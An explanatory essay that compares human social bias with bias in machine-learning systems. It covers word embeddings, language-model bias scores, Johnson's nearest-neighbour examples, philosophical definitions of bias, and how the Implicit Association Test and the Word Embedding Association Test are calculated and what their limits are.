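# Human social bias and machine learning bias: how far the comparison holds

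## The two kinds of bias and the claim that they are alike

Social bias is a systematic tendency to judge or treat people differently because of the group they belong to. Psychologists have studied it in people for about a century. Over the past decade or so, computer scientists have found something resembling it in machine-learning systems, which are programs that extract patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Many of these systems learn from text written by people, which raises the question of whether the two biases are analogous, and in what sense.

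People and language models both show an association of men with careers and women with family. In people, it appears in the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task that infers the strength of associations from differences in response speed. In language models, systems that learn to predict text and can then answer questions and carry out tasks, it appears in a task that borrows from the IAT. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, gave models a shuffled list of words such as "wedding" and "office" and asked them to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, beside each word. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the task with models from 2024 and 2025. On a scale where 1 means that every word went to the stereotypical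 name and 0 means no leaning, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.995, GPT-4.1 0.989, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.813 and Llama 3.3 70B 0.508. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the scores depend on the settings. When Claude Opus 4.1 reasoned step by step before answering, its score fell to 0.028, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's barely changed.

So people and at least some models lean the same way. Whether they do so for the same reason is a much harder question.

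### What the words mean

A stereotype is an association between a group and a trait or role, such as women with family. An attitude is a positive or negative association with a group or thing. *Implicit Bias*, a psychology chapter in a law book, gives the example of vegetarians, many of whom like tofu and dislike steak tartare. A person's attitude toward a group can differ from what their stereotype might suggest, so someone may think warmly of women and still picture them at home.

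Explicit bias is bias that a person or model states when asked directly. Implicit bias is bias that shows in an indirect task, whatever the person or model says when asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) gives the example of Frank, who sincerely believes that women and men are equally suited to careers outside the home but may still associate women with the home.

Many writers take "implicit" to mean unconscious. That reading would rule out the comparison from the start, since nobody knows what an unconscious attitude in a language model would be. The encyclopedia lists at least four uses of the word, including a special kind of mental state and a family of measuring instruments. Only a use that refers just to the task and its results applies to machines without further argument. That use may also be safer when describing people, since Apsel and Jones report growing doubt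 that indirect tests uncover hidden personal prejudice at all.

The word "bias" causes more confusion than any of these terms. In machine learning it can simply mean the prior information a learner brings to a new case, and no system can learn without some. Any finite set of examples fits many rules, so a learner that favoured none of them could not use the examples to make a prediction. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) start from this neutral sense in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, the paper at the centre of this debate. They reserve "stereotyped" for biases that come from aspects of human culture known to lead to harm, and "prejudiced" for actions based on those biases.

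An association between flowers and pleasantness is a bias in the neutral sense, and it bothers no one. Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines*, a blog post announcing an early draft of the paper, separates such innocuous associations from facts about the world (such as which jobs employ mostly women) and from prejudices that society rejects. According to the post, algorithms have no good way of telling these apart. The draft itself, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), makes the stronger claim that prejudice is "identifiable only by its negative consequences", so no purely algorithmic procedure could remove it, and someone who knows the society has to decide what counts as prejudice.

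Every learner has the neutral kind of bias, so we learn little from finding it in both people and models. The comparison becomes interesting when people and models have the same unfair associations.

### How a system learns from text

The simplest way to learn about words from text is to count their neighbours. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook on language technology, start with a window of four words on either side of a target word and tally what falls inside it. Some of their counts from Wikipedia:

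| | computer | data | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1,670 | 1,683 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 5 | 13 |

Each row is now a list of numbers standing for a word. The usual way to compare two rows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths (a row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries). With counts like these, the cosine is close to 1 when two words appear near the same other words in the same proportions, and close to 0 when they share almost no neighboring words. On these four columns, cherry and strawberry score 0.97, while cherry and digital score 0.02. Cherry and strawberry don't have to appear in the same sentence to score this high, so "co-occurrence" covers both words that appear together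 and words that appear near the same other words.

A word embedding compresses such a row into a shorter list of numbers that stands for the word, and words with similar contexts get similar numbers. The embeddings that Caliskan and colleagues examined have about 300 numbers per word and come from roughly 840 billion words of web text. Compression strengthens the general patterns in the raw counts and weakens the accidental ones. If "nurse" often appears near "she" and "her", and near other words that do the same, its numbers end up close to those of female words, even if no writer ever claimed that nurses are women.

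The writers' intent doesn't affect the counting. Harald Korneliussen pointed out in a comment on the Princeton CITP post that a text ranting about the association between men and programming would probably just strengthen it.

Modern language models also use embeddings, but they learn by prediction. Given the words so far, a model assigns a probability to each possible next word. After "so long and thanks for", the word "all" should get a high probability and "of" a low one. Training compares the prediction with the word that came next and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make that word a little more probable in that context. Pretraining repeats this step across very large amounts of text. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion words and pieces of words.

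Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a newer draft of the textbook, list what a model could pick up this way. From a sentence about roses, dahlias and peonies that ends in "flowers", it could learn what those things are. By the same procedure, a model trained on enough sentences that begin "The professor said that" and continue with "he" may learn a stereotype linking professors with men.

*Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) shows an example of this in Apertus-8B-Base, a model that has only been pretrained. The test sentence was "After receiving their degree, [name] wants to become a". The likely continuations for female names were concentrated in caregiving, assisting and teaching, with "nurse" and "teacher" prominent, while those for male names were concentrated in professional, athletic and executive work. The split was far from complete. "Doctor" leaned male by about 59 to 41, and the vague word "professional"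 by about 69 to 31.

Post-training then shapes how the model answers. In instruction tuning, the model learns from hundreds of thousands of questions and other instructions paired with responses. Preference alignment moves it towards responses that people rate more highly, and developers also use post-training to stop models expressing prejudice. A chat assistant is therefore the product of both text and deliberate correction, while a word embedding is the product of text alone. Much confusion about whether "AI" is biased the way people are comes from switching between the two without saying so.

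### How a person could learn the same pairings

In *Social biases in word embeddings and their relation to human cognition*, Caliskan and Lewis describe two ways language could teach a child that scientists are men. An adult could tell the child that men make better scientists, or the child could repeatedly hear "scientist" near "he", "him" and male names without anyone making that claim.

Infants already learn in a way similar to the second route. Eight-month-olds can find the boundaries between words in an unbroken stream of speech by tracking which sounds go together, and Caliskan and Lewis cite evidence of similar tracking in the physical and social worlds. Vocabulary also seems to grow this way. According to Jurafsky and Martin, people learn seven to ten new words a day up to the age of twenty, and research suggests that they pick up most of these as a by-product of reading. A reader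 who sees the unfamiliar word "ongchoi" near garlic, rice and salty sauces, where spinach usually appears, can guess without a definition that it is a leafy vegetable.

In theory, social bias can develop in the same way. A child hears mothers mentioned with dinner and school runs, and fathers with the office. Picture books and films repeat these pairings, and each repetition makes one idea bring the other to mind a little more readily. According to Apsel and Jones, this happens regardless of what the person believes, which would explain how Frank can hold his egalitarian view and still associate women with the home.

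The mechanism is easier to believe in a case that has nothing to do with politics. The verb "cause" is neutral in meaning, but English speakers use it mostly of bad things: damage, chaos, illness. The psychologists David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz, whose work Apsel and Jones build on, found that people rate such words as neutral when asked, but in indirect tasks respond to them as if they were good or bad, depending on the words they usually appear with. This is a correlation in ordinary usage, not an experiment on childhood learning, but it is what one would expect if people unintentionally learn which words occur together.

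Caliskan and Lewis review analyses that found gender stereotypes in popular books for children under six and in the speech that adults address to children. The books associate men with careers and women with family. Children's own stereotypes also grow with age. When asked to draw a scientist, about 60% of kindergartners draw a man, and by high school about 80% of students do. But children could also learn these stereotypes by seeing who goes out to work and who cooks, so the drawings don't show whether the stereotypes came from language or from observation.

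### The strong claim and the weak one

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan found human-like associations in embeddings learned only from text, and proposed a new default explanation for human prejudice. They argued that before attributing a prejudiced decision to institutions or explicit teaching, researchers have to rule out the simpler explanation that the person was unthinkingly repeating patterns picked up along with the language. In their view, researchers studying how stereotypes pass between generations should likewise first check whether learning the language is enough to produce some of that transmission.

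They called this a null hypothesis, the position that researchers hold until evidence rules it out. The label is somewhat questionable, because a null hypothesis is usually that there is no effect, whereas this one is that language causes prejudice. According to the Princeton post, the explanation is deliberately simplistic, because researchers should rule out simple accounts before adopting complicated ones. That is a reasonable rule for ordering research, but it isn't evidence that language causes prejudice. Language and institutions are also not really competing explanations. If employers promote men for decades, people will write about male managers, and a child who learns the association from that writing has learned it indirectly from the employers' decisions.

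The 2016 draft was less guarded. It raised the possibility that "mere exposure to everyday language" could account for the biases, and it said that language tools encounter language much as any human would. Hal Daumé III, a specialist in language processing, called the second claim "dubious" in a comment on the Princeton post, because the web is very different from speech. The published article does not contain that claim. Bryson (2017) wrote on her blog that the team had shown only that children could learn prejudice this way, not that they do. She added that this possibility makes it more likely that they do, which is fair, though no one knows how much more likely.

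Caliskan and Lewis later stated the idea more precisely as the "causal embedding hypothesis". They proposed that people who meet language whose statistics reflect a stereotype may acquire the stereotype from those statistics. They do not propose that the brain computes embeddings, and the hypothesis would still be true if people used the same co-occurrences by a different method. The strong claim is therefore easier to defend than its critics sometimes allow, because it is not refuted by the fact that brains and software work differently.

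The weak claim is that people and models show the same associations, in the same direction, on comparable tests. Bai and colleagues work at this level. They borrow tests from psychology because the tests need only observable behaviour, and they explicitly decline to use psychological findings to speculate about the mechanisms behind a model's biases. The weak claim can be useful without the strong one. For example, a company can find out whether its hiring software links women with secretarial work without knowing how children learn that association.

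The strong claim needs much more than resemblance. Suppose most managers in a country are men. Its newspapers will mention male managers more often, and a model trained on those newspapers will link men with management. People who work in the country's offices will make the same link, even if they never read a newspaper. Measurements of bias in the model and in the people would agree closely, even though neither the people nor the text had influenced the other. Influence can also run from people to text, because biased people write biased sentences. Caliskan and Lewis consider this reverse influence almost certainly real but compatible with their hypothesis.

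Even close agreement between human and machine associations therefore cannot settle whether language shapes the human ones. That would take an experiment in which people's associations change when only the language they encounter changes. The question is easier to answer for word embeddings, because they learn only from text. Caliskan and Lewis noted with some surprise that little work had tested directly whether language has this effect on people.

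## What would have to match for the comparison to hold

People and machines can give the same biased answers and have little else in common, so anyone judging the comparison has to specify which similarities count. In *Algorithmic Bias* (2020), the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that human and algorithmic biases are also similar in their origins and operation, and in how people should evaluate and reduce them. Her argument starts from one of the simplest learning programs and doesn't depend on language.

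### A stereotype without a rule

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores examples that someone has already labelled, and gives a new case the most common label among the stored examples closest to it. In Johnson's first example, the program stores the length and width of many skis and snowboards. When a new object arrives, the program finds the five stored objects with the closest measurements. If four are snowboards and one is a ski, it labels the new object a snowboard.

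She then replaces the skis with people. A programmer wants to predict who is good with computers and uses one measurement, age. Suppose there are ten stored cases. The people aged 22, 25, 31, 38 and 70 are good with computers, and those aged 45, 63, 67, 74 and 79 are bad. The new person is 69. These are the five closest cases:

| Age of stored case | Years from 69 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 | good |
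| 67 | 2 | bad |
| 74 | 5 | bad |
| 63 | 6 | bad |
| 79 | 10 | bad |

Four of the five are bad with computers, so the program labels the new person bad.

The program consists of ten ages with their labels, a subtraction and a count. It has no rule about older people, but with these ten cases it labels everyone under 46 "good" and everyone over 46 "bad". (At 46, the unskilled 67-year-old replaces the skilled 25-year-old among the nearest five, which changes the majority label to "bad".) A program with the explicit rule "people over 46 are bad with computers" would give the same answers. Even the skilled 70-year-old, entered as a new case, would be labeled "bad".

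Johnson calls this kind of bias "truly implicit" because the system behaves as if it contained a stereotype but does not contain one. This is narrower than the ordinary sense of implicit bias, which would include an unconscious belief that older people are bad with computers. Such a belief is not truly implicit, because the person still holds it.

Johnson argues that a person's mind could work the same way. She describes two people who each try to help an elderly colleague, Jan, join a Zoom interview. The first explains that Jan is elderly and that elderly people are bad with computers. The second can't explain why she stepped in, and says she believes elderly people are just as good with computers as anyone else. She may unconsciously believe otherwise, or she may be comparing Jan with people she has met before and drawing a conclusion from the ones most like Jan. In the second case, her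 mind doesn't contain the general belief, and her bias is truly implicit in the same way as the program's.

The program and the second colleague have done nothing unusual, since the same procedure sorts skis. Johnson's broadest conclusion from this is that induction, meaning any reasoning that goes beyond the evidence, needs the neutral kind of bias. The evidence always fits more than one conclusion, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. For example, a flat pattern of light on the eye fits many possible scenes, so a robot that sees as people do has to assume something, such as that light comes from above. Johnson counts all such assumptions as biases, whether harmful or useful, and holds that they form a single natural kind, a grouping that exists in the world and helps to explain things. On this view, research on harmless biases can teach us about harmful ones, and vice versa.

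### Whether the same function means the same mechanism

The human half of this argument shows that a mind could be biased without storing a stereotype, but nothing in the story of Jan shows that anyone's mind is like that. The second colleague would behave the same way if she had an unconscious belief, just as the classifier and the explicit rule give the same result for every age.

Trying to change their answers can distinguish the classifier from the program with the explicit rule. If two more people, aged 68 and 71 and both good with computers, are added to the stored cases, the five closest to the 69-year-old are now 68, 70, 67, 71 and 74. Three of those five are good with computers, so the classifier changes its answer. The program with the explicit rule keeps giving the old answer until someone edits the rule. How a bias responds to correction can therefore be evidence of what the system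 has stored, even when its answers are not. The test is less clear with people, because someone who holds a general belief may also give it up after meeting enough exceptions.

In *Varieties of Bias*, a later survey of philosophical theories, Johnson (2024) explicitly distinguishes the function of a bias from its mechanism. She imagines three evaluators who reject Mary's application to study mathematics. Mr. T has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thought. Ms. O professes equality, but Mary just seems less suitable to her. MatGPT, a program, compares Mary with past students who went on to successful careers, a disproportionate number of them men. All three move from "Mary is a woman" to "Mary is unsuitable", so on Johnson's account they share a function, but each carries it out differently. She treats the surface likeness as a reason to look for deeper differences.

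Such differences can exist within one person. Johnson's example in *The (Dis)unity of psychological (social) bias* (2024) is the assumption that men are dangerous. In perception, the assumption might be statistical, so that a person who has seen many images of men with weapons more readily sees an ambiguous object in a man's hand as a weapon. In thought, it might rest on essentialism, the belief that members of a group share a hidden nature that causes their visible traits. Johnson cites a 2009 study by Taylor and colleagues in which children aged 5 to 10 heard about a baby boy who went to live on an island of girls and women, or a baby girl who went to live among boys and men. The researchers asked whether the child in the story would like to sew or build things, and play with tea sets or toy trucks. The participants reliably predicted such behaviour from the baby's sex, though less often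 than they predicted physical traits from it.

The nearest-neighbour example leaves out essentialist bias, which depends on belief in a hidden cause, because a program that only compares cases does not represent hidden causes. Johnson suggests that the distinction between essentialist and perceptual bias also matters for remedies. Reasoning and argument may weaken an essentialist bias, while a perceptual one may respond better to repeated exposure to people who don't fit the stereotype.

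People are also less consistent than the classifier, which always gives the same answer about the same person as long as its stored cases stay the same. A person may judge Jan differently from one day to the next because they are tired or angry, even if they haven't met anybody new.

Language models raise a further difficulty because they can describe stereotypes, which Johnson's classifier could not do. When asked what stereotypes exist about older people, a language model can answer that they are supposedly bad with computers. This makes it harder to maintain that the stereotype is nowhere in the model, although being able to describe a stereotype is different from acting on it. The same distinction applies to Jan's second colleague, who has surely heard the stereotype and may or may not be using it. Johnson thought that her point about stereotypes without rules would apply even more strongly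 to complicated systems than to her toy one. This is plausible for systems that only sort cases, but it needs separate evidence for a model that can discuss stereotypes.

Johnson has since put more weight on the differences between people and machines. She and the philosopher Gabriel Dupre discuss programs that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A program and a judge may both label someone a "recidivism risk", but there is no guarantee that they used the same kind of reasoning. Johnson's CV lists their chapter, *Uncanny Performance, Divergent Competence*, as forthcoming (Johnson 2026).

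### Whether a bias has to be bad

To account for prejudice, Johnson supplements a definition of bias that covers even skis and snowboards with a narrower definition of social bias. The input of a social bias is that someone belongs to a social group, and its output is that the person has a trait stereotypical of that group. She treats whether a bias is bad as a separate question, which depends on such things as its accuracy, origins and effects. She argues that if every bias were bad by definition, the only alternative would be a form of objectivity that makes inductive reasoning impossible.

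In *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly instead makes error part of the definition of bias, which he describes as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. A referee who favours one team departs from the norm of impartiality. An evaluator who ignores Mary's excellent grades departs from the norm of following the evidence, and one who rejects her because he doesn't respect women departs from a moral norm. Kelly also allows a non-pejorative sense, in which a coin is biased because it departs from the standard of a fair coin.

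This fits ordinary speech, where calling someone biased is usually an accusation. As Johnson acknowledges in the survey, it also explains why people disagree so much about who is biased, since they disagree about the norms. It also explains why people tend to see more bias in others than in themselves, because they judge their own conduct by their own norms and find that it meets them.

The definition also covers cases that most people wouldn't call bias. Someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle" departs systematically from a standard. A review of Kelly's *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds the example of a basketball referee who misunderstands one rule and penalises the wrong player every time, equally often for both teams. He is incompetent but not biased. Kelly defends the definition by saying that he is sharpening a loose everyday concept and that some departures from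 ordinary usage are acceptable. The reviewer finds this too generous when it counts ordinary mistakes in logic as biases. These counterexamples matter little for social bias, because it already requires different treatment of different groups, and the referee treats both teams alike.

Kelly and Johnson disagree more seriously about whether bias is always a way of settling an open question. In *In Defense of Bias* (2025), Kelly replies to Johnson that many paradigmatic cases are not best understood in terms of underdetermination. Suppose that Mary's grades are outstanding and Mr. T rejects her anyway. It is odd to say that his bias settled a question the evidence left open, when he disregarded the evidence. Johnson concedes in her survey that confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, also appears not to settle an open question. She suggests in reply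 that such habits probably evolved from capacities that did. But this reply concerns where a bias came from rather than what it does now, and Johnson admits that the original problems are hard to pinpoint.

Other philosophers doubt that bias is a neutral kind. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that we should be suspicious of the idea that "bias" has a non-pejorative sense. If he is right, the technical sense in machine learning has little to do with what people mean by prejudice, and finding that sort of bias in both people and software would reveal nothing about prejudice in either. Khalidi and Mugg, whom Johnson discusses in a note to her survey, doubt that human biases form a single kind, because they don't have a common cause. Johnson replies that her kind is defined by its role in explanations, and that not all of these explanations are causal. That may be enough for a philosophical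 category, but applying a remedy for human bias to software requires a common cause, or something close to it.

The computer-skills example shows why a likeness between human and machine biases can't by itself show that they are wrong in the same way. If the ten stored cases are a fair sample of the population, "bad with computers" is a reasonable guess about a 69-year-old, though it may still be unfair to reject a 69-year-old job applicant because of it. In Johnson's version, the programmer collected the cases at a library on a day when high-school students were teaching residents of an assisted living facility to use social media, so the guess also misrepresents older people in general. A third possibility is that whoever labelled the cases was prejudiced and marked capable older people as bad. The program and its output could be identical in all three situations, but what is wrong with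 the output depends on where the cases came from and what someone does with the answer.

### Bias in the data and bias in the algorithm

In all three situations, any fault lies in the data or their use. Stinson (2022) objects in *Fuck the Algorithm* that Johnson considers only biased datasets, and so avoids the disputed question of whether an algorithm itself can be biased. Many AI researchers think it can't. In 2020, a program for sharpening blurred photographs turned Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote afterward that such systems are biased when their data are biased.

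Stinson's counterexample is alphabetical order, which Toronto-area school boards used in 2020 to assign children to online classes. Because hiring ran late, the classes at the end of the alphabet had no teachers, and pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for school to start. The data were accurate, so correcting them could not have prevented the delay. Stinson calculates from the 2000 US census that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of those who identified as white. Alphabetical order does no harm when every group gets the same treatment. Stinson once supervised an exam in a room of about 80 students with Z surnames, all but one of them Asian, and their desks were as good as everyone else's.

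Johnson's own example supports the objection. If the program consults only the closest of the ten stored cases instead of the closest five, its answer for the 69-year-old changes from "bad" to "good" with no change in the data, because the closest person is the skilled 70-year-old. The five-neighbour program's majority vote also labels everyone over 46 bad with computers, although only four of the five stored people over 46 are. This is a small case of bias amplification, in which a model shows a stronger association than its training data contain.

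Johnson's point that a system can act on a stereotype it doesn't contain still stands. But a common source is not enough for the comparison to hold. A person and a program could learn from the same newspapers and develop different biases if one retains the exceptions and the other lets the more common cases override them.

### Five possible matches

Johnson's four likenesses (origins, operation, evaluation and mitigation) can be turned into a checklist with two changes. Evaluation comes out, because it depends on norms that people and programs may not share. Operation divides into learning, storage and behaviour, because two systems can agree on one of these and differ on the others. That leaves five possible matches:

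1. Source: the person and the machine get the association from the same kind of material, such as written text, and not one from text and the other from watching who does which job.
2. Way of learning: they turn that material into an association by a similar process, such as keeping track of what tends to appear with what.
3. What is stored: they end up with the same sort of thing inside, whether that is a general belief, a set of remembered cases or a link of a certain strength.
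4. How it shows in behaviour: they lean the same way, and about as strongly, on comparable tasks.
5. How it yields to correction: the same changes weaken the bias in both, including when the system can switch to a proxy attribute, a harmless-looking feature such as a postcode that stands in for group membership.

The nearest-neighbour program and the program with the explicit rule match perfectly on the fourth point but not on the third or fifth, so matching behaviour doesn't show that the other points match. Which points must match depends on the claim. The weak claim, that people and models show the same associations on comparable tests, requires only the fourth. The strong claim, that people pick up prejudice from the statistics of language, requires the first and at least a rough match on the second, but not the third. Johnson's idea of truly implicit bias is mainly about the third, which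 is the hardest to observe in a person. She also accepts that people and machines might differ in ways outside her comparison, for example if human bias turned out to be essentially emotional.

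## Measuring bias in people and in text

Most of the comparison between human and machine bias relies on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) for people and the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) for text. The WEAT copies the design of the IAT but measures similarity between word embeddings instead of response speed. Researchers report the results of both as effect sizes, but whether these can be compared directly depends on how each is calculated.

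### The sorting task

The IAT assumes that people sort things faster when two categories that share a key already go together for them. In the career and family version, a name or word appears on a screen, such as "John", "Amy", "salary" or "wedding", and the participant presses a left or right key to sort it. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, set out the standard sequence of seven blocks. For careers and families it looks like this:

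| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | male names | female names |
| 2 | 20 | career words | family words |
| 3 | 20 | male names and career words | female names and family words |
| 4 | 40 | same as block 3 | same as block 3 |
| 5 | 20 | female names | male names |
| 6 | 20 | female names and career words | male names and family words |
| 7 | 40 | same as block 6 | same as block 6 |

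In the combined blocks (3, 4, 6 and 7), names alternate with career or family words, so the participant keeps switching between two sorting rules. Half the participants start with each pairing, because whichever comes first tends to look stronger. The test includes no questions about what participants think of women or careers.

Suppose a participant takes 750 milliseconds on average when men share a key with careers, and 900 when women do. The standard deviation of their response times, a measure of spread, is 350 milliseconds. Their D score is the difference divided by the spread:

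D = (900 − 750) / 350 = 0.43

Dividing by the person's own spread matters because slower people tend to have larger raw differences. Someone who took a third longer on every response would average 1,000 and 1,200 milliseconds, with a spread of about 467. Their difference would be 200 milliseconds instead of 150, but their D score would still be 0.43.

The full procedure calculates one such ratio from blocks 3 and 6 and another from blocks 4 and 7, then combines them. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, also tell researchers to drop any response slower than ten seconds and to exclude participants who answer more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 milliseconds, since they are usually just hitting keys.

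A D score of zero is supposed to mean no preference. Blanton and colleagues disputed this in 2015, arguing that on race tests the true neutral point is about half a standard deviation higher, so the IAT overstates the share of people who prefer white people by about 30%. In reply, the 2021 recommendations cite an analysis of 36 studies with 9,808 participants. It estimated the neutral point using a theory of how a person's associations should fit together, and put it at almost exactly zero. This supports the usual reading only if the theory is right, and Anthony Greenwald, who invented the IAT, also helped devise the theory.

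### What one person's score is worth

When people take the same IAT twice, their two scores correlate at about 0.50, according to a review of 58 studies that Greenwald and colleagues cite. Within a single sitting, scores from different parts of the test correlate at about 0.80. So the test is fairly consistent within a sitting, but only about half of the variation between people's scores reflects anything that lasts.

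The 2021 recommendations accept that one IAT is not reliable enough to diagnose an individual. They compare the IAT to blood pressure, which researchers measure several times and average. In data from a study of drinking, the average of eight IATs taken over two years had a reliability of 0.89, as the standard formula predicts for eight measurements that each have a reliability of 0.50: (8 × 0.50) / (1 + 7 × 0.50) = 0.89.

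Reliability shows only that a test measures something, not that an IAT score predicts how a person treats others. Estimates of how well it does so have fallen over time. Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist and critic of the test, reviews them in a preprint, *The Implicit Association Test at Age 21*. In 2009, Greenwald and others combined earlier studies and reported a correlation of 0.24 between IAT scores and behaviour between Black and white people, against 0.12 for questionnaires. In 2013, Oswald and colleagues re-examined the literature and found that IATs predicted almost nothing well except brain activity, and did no better than simple questions. A larger analysis in 2018, co-written by Greenwald, had a median correlation of 0.05. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so 0.24 corresponds to about 6% and 0.05 to 0.25%.

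*A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023) used far more data. Its 120,882 volunteers took one of four indirect tests per session and answered questions about 250 outcomes, such as which policies they supported and how they expected to feel when meeting members of another group. The outcomes were self-reported, so the study doesn't show how well the tests predict observed behaviour. A version of the IAT that covers only the stigmatised group predicted the answers clearly better than the ordinary IAT did. Axt and colleagues think this is probably because the ordinary IAT mixes attitudes to that group with attitudes to the other one.

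Some defenders of the IAT say it could be useful even if it measures the same thing as a questionnaire. Schimmack (2021) replies in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* that he finds no evidence it adds a practically significant amount to what questionnaires already predict. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Data from Behavior Analysis on Anti-Black Bias* (2026) describes the IAT's prediction of real-world discrimination as modest, but notes that small effects may still have serious consequences for society. Both can be right, because a slight tendency could affect many people across millions of decisions and still be useless for identifying which manager will discriminate.

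The better defence of the IAT is that it works for groups. Ratliff and Smith (2024), in *The Implicit Association Test*, accept that a person's score is likely to change from one occasion to the next, but report that averages change slowly. We should expect this if much of the individual variation is noise. If each person's D score moves by about 0.3 between sittings, and the movements are unrelated, the average for 900 people will move by only about 0.01.

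Group averages also vary in ways that make sense. Ratliff and Smith, who both have ties to Project Implicit, which runs the public IAT website, describe an analysis of 7.1 million results from 2007 to 2020. The average preference for straight over gay people fell by 65%, while the preferences for young and for non-disabled people stayed fairly stable. White people also show more anti-Black bias on average in the counties and states that depended most on slavery in 1860. Some psychologists conclude that the IAT is a better measure of places than of the people who live in them.

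Stability alone would be weak evidence, because a faulty scale can give the same wrong weight every time. The link to the history of slavery is more persuasive, although visitors to the website are not a representative sample. The averages matter most for a comparison with machines, because a large body of text combines the words of millions of writers, and nobody can recover a separate score for each of them.

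### Predicting the IAT from word counts

Five years before the WEAT appeared in print, Lynott, Kansal and colleagues (2012) tried to predict IAT results from text in their paper *Modelling the IAT*. They collected 16 IATs, with 1,825 participants in total, on subjects including race, gender, obesity, alcohol, doping in sport, and flowers and insects. Their text came from a 2006 collection of web pages with over a trillion words.

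For the flower test, they counted how often "flower" appeared near each pleasant word and "insect" near each unpleasant one, in either order and with at most three words between them. They then counted the opposite pairings and divided the first total by the second. If the expected pairings appeared 300 times and the opposite ones 150 times, the language score would be 2.

Across the 16 tests, the language scores correlated with the size of the human bias at 0.78 and accounted for about 61% of the variation. A second version, which used logarithms to stop very common words from dominating, gave almost the same result. The correlation is strong, but with only 16 tests, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.46 and 0.92 by the usual calculation. The tests also overlap, with three on obesity and three on gender.

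Lynott and colleagues concluded that the IAT may reflect "shallow, linguistic associations" instead of deeply held attitudes. They draw on the idea that people can answer a question about a concept either by retrieving what they know about it, including sights and feelings, or by relying on which words usually go together. In an earlier study they cite, participants judged whether objects had certain properties, such as whether an apple can be green. Word statistics predicted the fast answers, while perceptual information predicted the slow ones. Since the IAT demands speed, participants may link "fat" with "stupid" because they have often encountered the words together, whatever they think of fat people.

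This would help explain why the IAT predicts behaviour so poorly. It would also fit a hiring study that Lynott and colleagues describe, in which IAT scores helped predict whom people shortlisted but not the grades they gave each candidate. Shortlisting is the quicker judgement, so word associations might influence it more.

But word counts would predict IAT scores just as well if the IAT measured deep prejudices that people also express in writing, so the correlation doesn't establish the conclusion. Lynott and colleagues acknowledge that the influence could run in either direction, or in both. Their title, which continues "Implicit Association Test Reflects Shallow Linguistic Environment and not Deep Personal Attitudes", goes further than their evidence supports.

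Their model also gives one number per topic, so a single set of word counts predicts the same result for American and Chinese students who sort American and Chinese faces. As they point out, we would not expect the two groups to show the same bias.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Lynott and colleagues counted only direct neighbours, whereas Caliskan and colleagues built the WEAT to use the indirect links that word embeddings also capture. The WEAT is still "arguably the most popular benchmark" for word embeddings, according to *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025). Chat models need prompt-based tests instead.

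The test uses two lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. Let X be "programmer" and "engineer", and Y be "nurse" and "teacher". To keep the arithmetic short, let A contain only "man" and B only "woman". The first step gives every target word w an association score:

s(w) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

If "programmer" has a cosine of 0.40 with "man" and 0.25 with "woman", its score is 0.15. Suppose that "engineer" scores 0.05, "nurse" −0.25 and "teacher" −0.05. The second step compares the two target lists:

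d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s across X and Y

The average is 0.10 for the first pair of jobs and −0.15 for the second, a difference of 0.25. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.17, so d is about 1.46. (This is the version of the standard deviation that divides by one less than the number of words. Dividing by the number of words gives 0.148, and d becomes 1.69. With 50 words, the choice changes d by only about 1%.)

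Psychologists usually call an effect size of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so 1.46 looks enormous. The WEAT tests whether the result could be due to chance by shuffling the target words between the two lists. The p-value is the proportion of splits that give a difference at least as large as the real one. Four words can be split into two labelled pairs in only six ways. The real split gives the largest difference of the six, but with a meaningless set of four words it would still do so one time in six, so p cannot fall below about 0.17. The formula that Caliskan and colleagues printed counts only splits with a larger difference than the real one, which would make p zero here, a result far too strong for four words. With eight words in each list there are 12,870 splits, and the problem mostly disappears.

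Less obviously, the effect size cannot exceed 2 when the target lists are equally long. It reaches 2 only when all the words in X have the same score and all the words in Y share a lower score. Each word's score is then half the difference between those two scores away from the overall average. The standard deviation is therefore also half the difference, and dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives 2. Any variation within a list increases the standard deviation and makes d smaller.

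Effect sizes from people have no such upper limit. They depend on how much people vary, so d can be very large if nearly everyone shows a similar bias. One of the 16 IATs that Lynott and colleagues collected had an effect size of 3.65.

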